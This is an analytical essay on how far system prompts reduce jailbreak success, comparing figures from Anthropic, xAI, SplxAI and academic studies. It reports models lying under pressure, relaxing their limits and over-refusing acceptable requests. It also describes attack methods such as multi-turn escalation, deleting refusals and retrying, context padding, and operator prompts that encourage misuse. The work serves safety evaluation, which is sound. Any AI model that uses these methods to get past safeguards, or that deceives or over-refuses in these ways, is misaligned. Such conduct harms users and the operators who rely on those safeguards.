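One of the first well-known experiments added instructions instead of removing them. In *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) wrapped each user's message in text that reminded ChatGPT to answer responsibly. The success rate of their jailbreaks fell from 67.21% to 19.34%.

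Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 with a default system prompt that told the model to be helpful but safe. Within weeks, Meta stopped recommending the prompt as the default because it made the model refuse too many acceptable requests. *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) found that Llama 2's chat models were easier to jailbreak without that prompt.

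In *Is the System Message Really Important to Jailbreaks in Large Language Models?*, Zou, Chen and Li (2024) tested models including GPT-3.5 with no system prompt, a short one and a long one. They found that the models' resistance to jailbreaks depended on which setup they had.

Those models are all old now. A more recent test, *ProMoral-Bench* (2026), replaced a safety-minded role in GPT-4.1's prompt with a different role, and the attack success rate rose from 0.30 to 0.40. That increase of 10 percentage points comes from swapping one role for another, and deleting the role might have made a larger or smaller difference.

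### Four Claude models with and without a prompt

The most useful recent figures come from Anthropic, which tested its models with and without the consumer app's system prompt, with the filters off in both cases. The table gives the results it published in September 2026 for plain harmful requests, each sent once.

| Model | Harmless responses, bare | Harmless responses, with prompt | Failures, bare | Failures, with prompt |
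|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 3.33% | 0.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 3.06% | 0.46% |

For Fable 5.1, the system prompt prevented about ten of every eleven failures, roughly an elevenfold reduction. Fable's score without the prompt has a fairly wide margin of error, so the true reduction could be from about eightfold to sixteenfold. For Opus 5, the prompt prevented only about three of every five failures.

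The gains from the system prompt look small in percentage points because the models gave a harmless response at least 94% of the time even without it. On these requests, most of the harmless responses come from the weights, and the prompt prevents most of the remaining harmful ones.

The system prompt also changes how the models rank. Fable 5.1 was the weakest of the four without a prompt, but with one it matched Fable 5, the strongest, and did better than Opus 5.

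However, the four models didn't all have the same prompt. Opus 5's scores are identical to those Anthropic published in July, from tests with Opus 5's own prompt. Fable 5.1 had a newer prompt, parts of which Anthropic had revised after seeing where the model went wrong. The table therefore can't show whether Fable 5.1 responds better to instructions in general or just had instructions that suited it better. Running each model with the other's prompt would help separate these explanations.

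### Weaker bare models behind a stronger app

A model's failure rate in the app can be a misleading guide to how well it resists jailbreaks without its system prompt. With no system prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 failed on 2.54% of harmful requests, its successor Opus 5 on 3.66%, and Fable 5.1, Anthropic's newest model, on 5.33%. With their system prompts, the same three models failed on 1.21%, 1.46% and 0.47%. Fable 5.1 therefore failed least often in the app, but a developer who switched to it from Opus 4.8 and sent no system prompt would have seen failures more than double.

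Part of the increase may have come from the models becoming less cautious. Over the same three releases, their over-refusal rate without a system prompt fell from 0.35% to 0.09% and then to zero.

Requests about illegal drugs are a recurring weakness. They contributed to the lower scores that both Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 received without a system prompt, and they were the main reason that Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released three weeks after Fable 5.1, scored slightly below Opus 5.

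### What the prompt costs in refusals

The prompt makes every model refuse more of the acceptable requests on sensitive subjects.

| Model | Over-refusal, bare | Over-refusal, with prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% |

Whether the prompt is worth using depends partly on who uses the product. With Fable 5.1, it would prevent about 486 harmful answers per 10,000 harmful requests like those in the test, and cause about 34 wrongful refusals per 10,000 acceptable requests on sensitive subjects. So if users send more than about 14 of these acceptable requests for every harmful one, the wrongful refusals it causes outnumber the harmful answers it prevents. That ratio seems easy to exceed in a consumer app. An operator might still prefer to have the prompt, since wrongly refusing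 a question usually does much less damage than giving real help with violence.

Sonnet 5 got a worse bargain. Its prompt prevented fewer failures than Fable 5.1's and caused almost three times as many extra refusals.

### Longer conversations

The system prompt made a much larger difference in some of Anthropic's longer conversations. The table shows the share of these conversations in which each model behaved appropriately, first without its system prompt and then with it.

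| Model | Child safety | Suicide and self-harm | Elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84% → 100% | 60% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86% → 99% | 69% → 90% | 91% → 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% → 96% | 63% → 90% | 91% → 87% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% → 98% | 58% → 100% | 88% → 93% |

Testing only single requests can miss most of the system prompt's effect on child safety. Without the prompt, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 99.90% of single requests, so the prompt could add very little. In longer conversations, the model failed 16% of the time without the prompt and never failed with it.

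Anthropic's reviewers describe behaviors that help explain the gap. In long conversations, the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed limits it had already set. It was also slightly more likely than the previous model to speak as an extremist when the user framed the request as an academic or historical exercise. The app's system prompt reduced these problems but did not eliminate them.

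The system prompt brings the largest gains on suicide and self-harm, but these gains are also the least like resistance to a jailbreak. Much of the improvement is in how carefully the model talks to someone in distress, and less is in whether a user can persuade it to give forbidden help. The reviewers' main complaint about Fable 5.1 without the system prompt was that it sometimes acknowledged that self-harm can bring relief, or agreed with a user's fears about seeking help. It did so in replies that discouraged self-harm and directed the user to other people for support. Before the launch, Anthropic added a line to the prompt telling the model not to describe self-harm as effective, even if the user says it is.

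This test is also small. If the published margins are ordinary 95% intervals, Anthropic ran about 50 such conversations on Fable 5.1 without the system prompt. The rise from 60% to 94% would then mean about 20 failures without the prompt and 3 with it. That difference is too large to be chance, but the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

Differences of four or five points between models in these tests mean very little, because scores can vary by roughly that much by chance. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, and Anthropic tested both without safeguards, so their bare scores should have been the same. Instead, Fable 5 scored 58% on self-harm to Mythos 5's 54%, and 88% on elections to Mythos 5's 93%.

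By that standard, the prompt had no clear effect on the election conversations, in which a simulated user might seek help cloning a politician's voice or spreading invented election claims. Without the prompt, the models failed about a tenth of the time, so there was room for improvement. Their failure rate without it was only slightly higher on child safety, where adding the prompt removed most of the failures.

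Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. The reason may be that the prompt has detailed rules about children and self-harm, while its political rules are mostly about treating different viewpoints evenly. If so, the gains come from instructions about particular dangers rather than from simply having a long, cautious prompt.

### Which part of the prompt did the work

Anthropic credits the prompt's safety instructions with the improvement. But its comparison removes the entire prompt, including product information and style rules, so it can't show how much those instructions contributed.

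The style rules might matter more than expected. Willison noticed that Anthropic added an instruction to Fable 5.1's prompt to keep responses focused and brief. In many of its failures, the bare model refused the explicit request but then gave closely related practical details. A model that wrote less might stop before reaching those details, even if it were no more likely to refuse. Anthropic seems to see a connection too, at least for self-harm. Its reviewers found Opus 5's replies too long and detailed, and the company's changes to that model's prompt included an instruction to keep them concise.

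Testing Anthropic's explanation would take a third condition, with only the safety instructions removed from the prompt. If the failure rate stayed close to 0.47%, the rest of the prompt would account for most of the reduction in failures. If it rose to about 5%, Anthropic's explanation would be right. The two conditions Anthropic published are still the right comparison for a developer moving from the app to the API.

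Some of Opus 5's 2.2-point gain could come from reasoning rather than the system prompt. Its bare score averages runs with and without reasoning before the answer, but the model always reasons in the app. Fable 5.1 always reasons in both settings, so its gain doesn't have this problem.

### When the same model's score changed

The change in Fable 5's results between the two reports is hard to interpret. In July, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 failed on 1.49% of harmful requests with its system prompt. In September the figure was 0.46%, although the model's failure rate without the prompt was unchanged. The measured effect of the prompt therefore grew from 1.57 to 2.60 percentage points.

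Anthropic attributes changes in older models' results to routine updates to its tests. It is more likely that Anthropic reran the app version with a stricter prompt, because a change to the test requests or the grading would probably have changed the score without a system prompt too. The other results mostly fit this explanation. The prompted model's over-refusal rate rose from 0.49% to 0.59%, and its scores on the long conversations about self-harm rose from 96% to 100%, although the second increase is small enough to be chance.

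If that explanation is right, rewriting the prompt prevented about two-thirds of the remaining failures without changing the weights. The effect of the system prompt would then be specific to one version of the text, which the company can replace at any time. The figures for Fable 5.1 likewise may not hold for its successor, Fable 5.2.

### How far these tests are from jailbreaks

Anthropic's single-request tests contain no attacks. In the longer conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 plays the user, following a description of the user's character, aims and tactics that Anthropic's policy experts wrote. This simulated user can respond to what the tested model says, but it doesn't search for the wording that works best. A system prompt that helps against it may help much less against someone who keeps adjusting the attack.

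Anthropic has another test with a more determined attacker, a helpful-only model that makes up to 400 calls to the tested model to complete a cyberattack, such as building working ransomware. The attacker finds out when the safeguards have blocked it and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. But Anthropic ran this test with safeguards on, to see how well the whole system resists attack, and reports no comparison with and without the system prompt.

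Anthropic's test of malicious coding also can't separate the effect of the system prompt from that of the weights, because it always runs with the system prompt of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The test consists of 61 harmful requests, each run ten times, and Fable 5.1 refused 90.3% of the time. This result can't be compared with the chat results, because the requests and the scoring are different. Even the same model's score can change between reports, as when Opus 5's refusal rate went from 89.0% to 83.6% after Anthropic updated the test.

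These limitations affect what we can conclude from the figures about jailbreaks, but not the comparison for ordinary misuse, where most people will type a harmful request once or twice and give up. For those users, the app's prompt makes an already low failure rate much lower.

### xAI's safety prompt

In 2025 xAI, which makes the Grok models, relied on the system prompt more openly than Anthropic did. Its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes a refusal policy in the system prompt that told the model to decline requests showing a clear intention to do serious harm, such as violent crime, child sexual exploitation or hacking. xAI also used the system prompt to warn the model about jailbreaks.

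A month later the company went further with a smaller model. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), xAI placed a fixed safety prompt before every conversation, including those through the API, and added any system prompt from the developer after it. Developers usually control the whole system prompt, but here they could only add restrictions, not remove xAI's instructions. A researcher who sent Grok 4 Fast no system prompt would still have been testing the model with xAI's safety prompt in place.

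xAI reports that the refusal policy greatly reduced harmful answers and that the warning about jailbreaks greatly reduced the attack success rate. It tested Grok 4 on thousands of harmful requests in six languages. With the protections in place, the API version answered 0% of the plain requests, 0% of those with a jailbreak in the user's message and 1% of those with a jailbreak in the system prompt, to the nearest percentage point.

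But xAI doesn't give the corresponding rates without the policy. The published table would look the same whether the unprotected model had answered 5% of the requests or 60%. Both versions of Grok 4 also have input filters that reject some kinds of harmful request before the model answers. The protected product did well on xAI's own test, but the results don't show how much of that was due to the prompt.

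xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) repeats the claim in almost the same words, as does the one for Grok 4 Fast. Since none of the three gives the unprotected rates, the repetition adds little evidence.

xAI's explanation for the effect is that the model reasons explicitly about the policy before it answers. The company says that this also makes the refusals more precise, so that the model declines only requests with a clear intention to cause harm. It is a plausible account, and one result for Grok 4 Fast supports it indirectly, although that result concerns lying. xAI used 1,000 questions that put the model under pressure to contradict its own beliefs. It then added a few sentences to the system prompt telling the model to answer truthfully.

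| Grok 4 Fast | Dishonest answers, without the instruction | Dishonest answers, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 47% | 21% |
| Without reasoning | 63% | 54% |

The instruction reduced dishonesty by 26 percentage points when the model could reason but by only 9 when it couldn't, as we would expect if the model used its reasoning to apply the instruction. xAI's experiment was also better controlled than Anthropic's in one respect, because xAI added a short instruction and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. A similar table for the refusal policy would have answered the question the Grok 4 results leave open.

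### A test by a company that sells prompts

SplxAI, an outside company, published results for Grok 4 with and without a system prompt. It tested the model with no system prompt, with a short set of safety rules like those an ordinary software company might use, and with a version that SplxAI rewrote using a tool it sells for strengthening system prompts. The scores for the two prompted conditions are from SplxAI's *Grok 4 Without Guardrails?*, and higher scores are better.

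| System prompt | Security score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30% | 0.42% |
| Basic | 90.74% | 98.81% |
| Strengthened by SplxAI's tool | 93.6% | 100% |

Taken at face value, this result means that Grok 4 had almost no resistance of its own and a few lines of instructions supplied the rest. Anthropic found the opposite: its models handled most requests well even without a system prompt. But the two tests are too different to compare directly, because SplxAI was trying to break the model and Anthropic was mostly sending plain requests. Resistance without a system prompt also varies by model, and GPT-4o scored 33.78% on security, which is poor but far better than Grok 4.

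SplxAI has an obvious interest in showing that a model without a good prompt is dangerous. The most interesting number in its table is less flattering to its product. The basic prompt accounts for almost the whole improvement, and the company's tool added only about 3 points on security and 1 on safety. (It did more for a third score, on keeping to the business's purposes, which rose from 86.18% to 98.2%.)

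Even those small gains may be overstated. The tool finds attacks that succeed, then rewrites the prompt and retests it until the model resists them. A prompt tuned this way will do well on those attacks but could do worse on new ones.

SplxAI's near-zero scores are also hard to reconcile with xAI's report that Grok 4 answered almost none of the harmful requests xAI tested. SplxAI's attacks may have been much stronger, or xAI may not yet have added its own safety instructions when SplxAI ran the test. In the second case, both companies could be right, and the difference between their results would indicate how much Grok 4 depended on its prompt.

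### From the prompt into the weights

The later Grok models are harder to compare. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that the model answered 7% of plain harmful requests with reasoning on and 5% with it off, compared with 0% for Grok 4. Because the model changed, the increase can't be attributed to a change in the prompt.

By April 2026 xAI was training its refusal policy into the model. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes training on examples that reason about the policy, followed by reinforcement learning on both harmful and harmless requests. The resulting model answered 0% of plain harmful requests and 1% of those with a jailbreak in the user's message. The jailbreak figure was 2% when several copies of the model worked together on an answer.

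Grok 4 and Grok 4.20 both score 0% on plain requests. According to xAI, much of Grok 4's result came from a policy in its system prompt, and at least part of Grok 4.20's came from a policy in its weights. As with context distillation, the equal scores don't show how much worse either model would do without its system prompt. Again, xAI reports that its training greatly improved robustness but doesn't give the score without that training.

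xAI's *Model Card* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5, released in July 2026, complied with 0.73% of the jailbreak requests it should have refused. This single rate covers a wide range of jailbreaks, including some spread over several turns and some placed in the system prompt. It is a good result for the protected model, but it can't show how much each layer of protection contributed.

The April tests included one comparison of system prompts, in the opposite direction from the others. xAI used an automated tool to build detailed scenarios in which the model acts as an agent and someone tries to get it to misbehave. xAI then ran scenarios in which the system prompt itself encouraged misuse.

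| Model | Cooperated with misuse as an agent | The same, when the system prompt encouraged misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 16% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 | 24% | 20% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 32% |

The harmful system prompts made no difference to Grok 4 and seemed, if anything, to make Grok 4.1 slightly more careful, but they nearly doubled the rate of misuse with Grok 4.20. xAI regards this increase as a side effect of making the model better at following its system prompt. That ability helps a model carry out an operator's safety instructions more reliably, but it can also make the model more dangerous when the operator wants to misuse it.

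## Why the same instructions protect in one setting and fail in another

A system prompt's effect depends on how the model processes it together with the rest of the conversation. The same instructions can therefore work differently when the model, the surrounding text or the attacker's method changes.

### How the words take effect

To choose each token, a model calculates how much every earlier token should influence the choice. Researchers call this attention. Each earlier token gets a score, and the weight of token *i* is

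exp(*s*ᵢ) / [exp(*s*₁) + … + exp(*s*ₙ)],

where *s*ᵢ is its score and *n* is the number of tokens so far. The weights always add up to 1, so every new token takes some weight from the others.

Suppose a safety prompt has 60 tokens, each with five times the weight of an ordinary token. If 240 ordinary tokens follow, the prompt gets 56% of the total weight. If 60,000 follow, it gets 0.5%. Real models make many of these calculations for every token and can learn to give instructions much higher scores, so the decline needn't be this steep. But the example gives a reason to expect a prompt to lose influence as the input grows.

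Mu and colleagues found two signs that too little attention to the system prompt is only part of the problem. Increasing a model's attention to the prompt while it was writing barely improved how well it followed the prompt. And when they tried to distract models with examples of unrelated tasks, spreading the examples over several turns usually did more damage than putting the same number in one message.

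A different method worked better. The software scores each possible next token twice, with and without the system prompt, and then calculates

score = score without prompt + γ × (score with prompt − score without prompt).

Setting γ to 1 gives the ordinary prompted model, and a larger γ amplifies the difference the prompt makes. On the test with unrelated examples, a larger γ raised the pass rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 62% to 79%. Mu and colleagues chose the best setting for each test, so this may somewhat overstate the gain. Still, the result suggests that the instructions were already affecting the model's calculations, but often too weakly to change the answer.

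Safety instructions may also act on the same internal mechanism as safety training. Kissane and colleagues could make pretrained models refuse by adding a "refusal direction" to their internal activity. In related 2024 work cited by Park and colleagues, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues linked refusal in chat models to a single direction of this kind, and Zheng, Yin and colleagues found that safety prompts can shift a model's activity along a direction associated with more refusal.

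### Training a model to obey its prompt

Mu and colleagues also showed how much obedience to a system prompt depends on training. They collected 1,850 real system prompts and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about ten user messages for each, half of which conflicted with the prompt. They added good answers to these messages to a larger set of training examples. In a second stage, they trained models on pairs of answers to the same message, one better and one worse.

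The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. In the last test, the model has to guard an access code against attacks from people who played this as an online game.

| Pass rate | Meta's version | After both stages | After answer pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the rules in real system prompts | 47.3% | 66.9% | 72.0% |
| Ignoring examples of unrelated tasks | 61.9% | 81.0% | 83.3% |
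| Guarding an access code | 55.5% | 78.5% | 46.9% |

The model trained only on answer pairs was the best at following ordinary rules and the worst at guarding the code. A developer who checks that a model follows a system prompt in normal use therefore learns little about whether it will do so under attack.

Reasoning had similarly uneven effects. OpenAI's o3-mini, an early reasoning model, ignored the unrelated examples 81.5% of the time, compared with 54.6% for GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering. The two models guarded the code about equally well. Mu and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps a model find the relevant instruction in a long input more than it helps the model settle a conflict between instructions.

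In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six models from 2024 or earlier on 1,200 such conflicts. For example, the system prompt might ask for at least ten sentences while the user asked for fewer than five. Given only one of the two instructions, the models followed it 75% to 91% of the time. Given both, they followed the system prompt in only 10% to 46% of their answers, depending on the model. Larger models weren't reliably better, since GPT-4o followed the system prompt slightly less often than the smaller GPT-4o mini.

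These conflicts were only about format, and it isn't obviously wrong to give users the length they asked for. Safety training also pushes the model towards refusing, which supports safety instructions but not formatting rules. So the figures probably understate how often these models would obey a safety instruction. They are better evidence that the system prompt's priority achieved little without support from safety training.

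Geng and colleagues' results give only mixed support to their further claim that models respond more to social authority than to the system prompt's official priority. They put both instructions in one user message and attributed them to sources of different rank, such as a chief executive and an intern. If the attribution made no difference, the models would follow the higher-ranking source about half the time. The three models they tested followed the chief executive 54%, 32% and 70% of the time. Only an appeal to expert consensus clearly worked on all three, at 62% to 78%. That is still a concern for anyone relying on a system prompt, because any user can claim that most experts agree.

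### One prompt on five models

In *Sysformer* (2025), Sharma, Jin and colleagues gave five models the same short system prompt, taken from Llama 2. The prompt told the model to be helpful, respectful and honest, and to answer as helpfully as possible "while being safe". The test had about 30 harmful requests and 30 acceptable ones.

| Model | Refused harmful requests | Refused acceptable requests |
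|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 30% |
| Mistral 7B | 83% | 13% |
| Zephyr 7B | 33% | 7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10% | 3% |

This comparison includes no test without the prompt, so it can't show how much the prompt added to each model. Sharma and colleagues infer from the low rates that Zephyr and Phi had little safety training. The prompt also leaves the model to work out what "safe" means, so it would give little help to a model that never learned to tell safe from unsafe.

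They then trained a small network to adjust the prompt for each user message. The network changes the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, so the adjusted prompt needn't correspond to any words. The model's weights stay the same. Phi went from refusing 10% of harmful requests to refusing 90%, although it also refused 20% of acceptable ones. The model had evidently been able to refuse all along, but the original wording hadn't got it to do so.

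Jailbreaks were harder to defend against, and the adjusted prompts did about as well as the fixed one across 16 kinds of attack. Sharma and colleagues then added examples of six of these attacks to the network's training. Most models refused more often as a result, even under attacks that weren't in the training. In a wider test with 22 attacks that were also absent from the training, four of the models refused an average of 48% to 73% of the time.

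### Personality prompts that don't mention safety

Park and colleagues tested whether a system prompt can affect jailbreaks without mentioning safety. They used seven open models from 2023 or 2024, with 7 to 13 billion weights each, and five prompts that each gave the model a personality by describing one of psychology's "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

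The experiment used three kinds of attack on 50 harmful requests. The first uses another language model to rewrite the request over several rounds. The second uses the target's token probabilities to search for text that works, and the third gradually improves jailbreaks that people have written. All three were tuned to the model in its default state and then left unchanged. GPT-4 judged the answers.

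Attack success rose under at least one personality for 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack. The table shows some of the results.

| Model and attack | Default | Range across five personalities |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, probability search | 2% | 10–58% |
| Llama-2 13B, probability search | 14% | 6–38% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, probability search | 90% | 38–86% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, improved human jailbreaks | 54% | 2–58% |
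| Mistral 7B, improved human jailbreaks | 8% | 8–20% |
| Vicuna 7B, probability search | 96% | 94–98% |

The count of 18 overstates how consistent the effect is. In 11 of those 18 combinations, the largest rise came from four requests or fewer, with each request adding two percentage points. With five personalities tested, some small rises would probably appear by chance. Attack success also fell under at least one personality in 12 of the 21 combinations.

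No trait was safe or unsafe in general. In Llama-2 7B, the conscientious personality raised the success rate of one attack from 2% to 58%, left the second unchanged at 16%, and lowered the third from 4% to 2%.

The jump also didn't recur on two other sets of harmful requests, where the probability search failed every time against Llama-2 7B, whatever the personality. The results for Llama-2 13B were more consistent. In all three sets, the open personality made it most vulnerable and the agreeable one made it least vulnerable.

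Ordinary job descriptions had effects just as large. Park and colleagues took 15 role prompts from a public collection and ran the probability search again. Every role raised Llama-2 7B's jailbreak rate above its default of 2%, from 10% as an executive assistant to 86% as a creative writing coach. On the 13B model, the rates ranged from 4% as a performance engineer to 64% as a philosophy tutor. A data analyst prompt led to a rate of 74% on the 7B model but 12% on the 13B model, so a developer could hardly have predicted the effect from the job.

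Exact wording mattered too. The researchers had GPT-4o write ten close paraphrases of each personality prompt and tested them on Llama-2 13B. On average, the traits ranked in the same order, which suggests their meaning has some effect. But for all five traits, the paraphrases were worse for safety than the originals, by an average of 6 to 17 points. The original agreeable prompt lowered attack success from 14% to 6%, while its paraphrases raised it to an average of 18%.

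Without a jailbreak, attack success was 0% in every state, so none of these personalities made the models answer plain harmful requests. One way to reconcile these results is to suppose that a personality adds a fixed amount, say 2, to the log-odds of a harmful answer. A plain request that would succeed 0.1% of the time then succeeds 0.7% of the time, which a test with 50 requests would probably miss. A jailbreak that would succeed 27% of the time now succeeds 73% of the time. An irrelevant prompt could therefore look harmless on plain requests and still make a harmful answer much more likely once an attack has brought the model close to answering.

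Measurements inside Llama-2 13B are loosely consistent with this account. Park and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal activity, just before it answered, whether an attack would succeed. Across the default state and the five personalities, the model's average position on the classifier's scale correlated at 0.94 with attack success. A correlation that high is less impressive with only six points, and a classifier that predicts individual outcomes well will also roughly track their averages. On the 15 job prompts, which the classifier hadn't seen, the correlation was 0.61. Neither correlation shows that the change in internal activity caused the change in refusals.

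### Adding examples to a safety prompt

Developers often put sample conversations in a prompt to show the model what they want. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, report that such examples help one style of safety prompt and hurt another. They tested a role prompt, which told the model that it was a safe and harmless assistant, and a task prompt, which told it that its task was to give safe answers. Both told it to refuse harmful requests. The researchers then added three examples, either ordinary questions with answers or harmful requests with refusals.

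Both prompts worked well without examples. Under six kinds of jailbreak, the role prompt raised Qwen3-8B's rate of safe answers from 75.6% to 98.8%, and the task prompt raised it to 93.1%. Adding examples made the largest difference in an older model, Qwen-7B-Chat. Adding three ordinary questions as examples, one of them about the capital of France, lowered its rate from 96.5% to 75.3% with the task prompt but raised it slightly with the role prompt.

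The evidence that examples hurt task prompts is stronger than the evidence that they help role prompts. On the main set of requests, Wang and colleagues report average gains of about 2 points for the role prompt, but those averages exclude a model in reasoning mode that got worse, while the task prompt's average losses include it. Across all five models, the role prompt's score changed by an average of +0.1 points with ordinary examples and −0.9 with example refusals, compared with −6.6 and −8.7 for the task prompt. Across all four sets of requests, examples slightly lowered the average for both styles.

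Wang and colleagues think that the examples draw attention away from the task instructions but reinforce the model's role. But the same examples would draw attention away from a role prompt too, which is a problem for the first half of that explanation. The difference may also have less to do with roles and tasks than with the wording of these two texts. Park and colleagues' paraphrases show how much wording can change results.

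### Long inputs and attackers who adapt

Lowet and Kurzeja compared system prompts with removable adapters they had trained on documents about Anthropic's constitution. They tested mainly on Qwen3.5-4B, a recent but small model. One system prompt was three sentences telling the model to refuse harmful requests and help with safe ones. The other was a 4,900-word abridgement of the constitution. The table gives attack success rates calculated from the changes they published. The adapter figures are averages over three training runs.

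| Attack | No defence | Short safety prompt | Constitution prompt | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three fixed attacks, average | 28% | 5% | 11% | 5% |
| A fourth fixed attack | 56% | 36% | 13% | 1% |
| Up to 75 random variations | 76% | 16% | 32% | 13% |
| Up to 15 attempts by a model that learns from the replies | 44% | 26% | 19% | 3% |
| Gradual escalation over several turns | 99% | 96% | 99% | 75% |
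| Approach through related topics over several turns | 95% | 90% | 92% | 59% |

The short prompt matched the adapter on three of the four fixed attacks and came close on the random variations. It fell well behind when the attacker could learn from the model's replies, even though that attacker had only 15 attempts instead of 75, so feedback seems to have mattered more than the number of attempts. When attacks ran over several turns, neither prompt gave much protection, and the adapter still failed more often than it worked.

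A badly written prompt is an unlikely explanation, because Lowet and Kurzeja tried 20 versions of each kind of prompt and found no large differences in how well the versions defended the model. The adapters generally had similar advantages on three other small models, but these were smaller and less consistent.

They also tested the effect of distance by inserting up to 65,536 tokens from *The Horse in History*, a 1908 book, between the system prompt and the fourth fixed attack. The prompts protected the model less as the padding grew, while the adapter kept working. An adapter changes the calculation at every token, so it doesn't depend on the model attending to the start of the input.

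With enough padding, the prompted model did worse than the unprompted model with the same padding. Lost attention alone wouldn't explain this, because a model that completely ignored its prompt should do as well as one without a prompt. The prompts' encouragement to be helpful may have kept influencing the model after their warnings stopped working. The short prompt, for example, told the model to help with legitimate requests "fully, directly, and without hedging", and a disguised request may look legitimate. However, the padding result comes from a single attack, and padding also affected the unprompted model, whose attack success rate first fell from 55% to 48% and then rose to 64%.

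### Why Claude's prompt helped in long conversations

Anthropic's app prompt greatly reduced Fable 5.1's failures in long conversations about child safety and self-harm, but Lowet and Kurzeja's prompts barely helped over several turns.

The attackers were very different. Anthropic's simulated user doesn't search for wording that works. Lowet and Kurzeja's attacker was a 27-billion-parameter model modified not to refuse, and its target had only 4 billion parameters. In the escalation attack, it could also delete a refusal from the conversation and try another route, up to ten times. That would defeat some of the instructions in Anthropic's prompt, such as the one telling the app's model to stay cautious for the rest of a conversation after refusing on child-safety grounds, because the refusal would no longer be in the conversation.

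The target models and their prompts also differed. Fable 5.1 is far more capable than a 4-billion-parameter model and probably much better at applying long instructions. The constitution prompt was thousands of words long but did no better than the short one over several turns, so length alone doesn't explain the prompts' different effects. Anthropic's app prompt has specific rules about grooming and self-harm, while the constitution mostly sets out general principles.

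Part of the contrast comes from measuring in percentage points. The fall in attack success from 99.2% to 96.0% is only 3 points but 1.6 in log-odds, while Fable 5.1's improvement on self-harm is 34 points and 2.3 in log-odds. The 1.6 figure is very uncertain because the undefended model resisted so few attacks. Even so, the short prompt may have had a real effect that made little practical difference because the model was so vulnerable.

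The difference in attackers seems to me the most important of these, because the same short prompt failed against attacks over several turns but did well against fixed attacks on the same model. Running the escalation attack on a Claude model with and without the app's prompt would test this.

### Who writes the system prompt

A safety prompt can protect a product only if the defender controls it. Anyone with API access can usually omit the safety instructions or replace them with harmful ones. Training a model to obey its system prompt more reliably therefore helps whoever wrote the prompt, including an attacker. For example, xAI found that harmful system prompts nearly doubled Grok 4.20's cooperation with misuse.

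Well-meaning developers can also weaken a model. The people who wrote Park and colleagues' job descriptions presumably wanted a writing coach or a data analyst and had no reason to test those prompts against jailbreaks.

The defender also needs the model to distinguish the system prompt from other text. Mu and colleagues report that the chat format of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, put the system prompt before the conversation with no marker to identify it. R1 did poorly on many of their tests, and they think its developers didn't prioritise obedience to system prompts. They also tried labelling every token inside the model with its source, which should make it harder for a user to impersonate the operator, but this didn't clearly improve results on their adversarial tests.

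Sharma and colleagues' adjustable prompt raises a related risk. Their network rewrites the prompt based on the user's message, so the user has some influence over the defender's instructions. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker might exploit this but expect such attacks to be difficult.

When a model is served through an API, an adapter is harder to bypass than a system prompt because it isn't part of the text the developer sends. The company running the model can keep the adapter active regardless of the system prompt. If the weights are downloadable, whoever runs the model can remove the adapter as easily as the prompt.

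## What makes published comparisons misleading

Much of what people believe about models and system prompts comes from comparing published attack success rates. In a position paper at the 2025 machine learning conference NeurIPS, Chouldechova and colleagues argue that such comparisons often can't support the conclusions researchers draw from them. They say the two rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and the tests must measure those quantities accurately. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail the first condition, no matter how many patients it enrolled.

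Several common practices in jailbreak research break one of these conditions, and most of them can shift credit between a model and its instructions.

### One try or hundreds

The main example in that paper is a 2023 comparison by Huang, Gupta and colleagues, who reported that their new attack on Llama 2 13B succeeded on 89% of harmful requests, compared with 31% for an older attack. But for their own attack, they generated 392 answers to each request under varying settings and used a scoring model to pick the most harmful one. For the older attack, they generated one answer. If a request has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer on each try, 392 tries will produce at least one harmful answer 98% of the time.

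Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how often repeating a request, with no jailbreak, would get a harmful answer. They sent Llama 2 7B 160 requests from another group's evaluation, 50 times each, with sampling set to be very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged harmful. The best jailbreak in the original evaluation had scored 88% over about 50 tries, though with a different grader.

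In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three open models. On Vicuna, an older chat model, an attack that keeps rewording the request did better than one that uses a fictional scenario by 32 percentage points. When they allowed each attack at most five answers per request, the rewording attack did worse by 50 points. They also reduced the number of separate searches it could run, so the limit on answers may not explain the whole reversal. They also sent plain requests to Llama 2 7B. Under their most detailed grading method, no answers counted as harmful when they collected one per request, but when they collected 100, half of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

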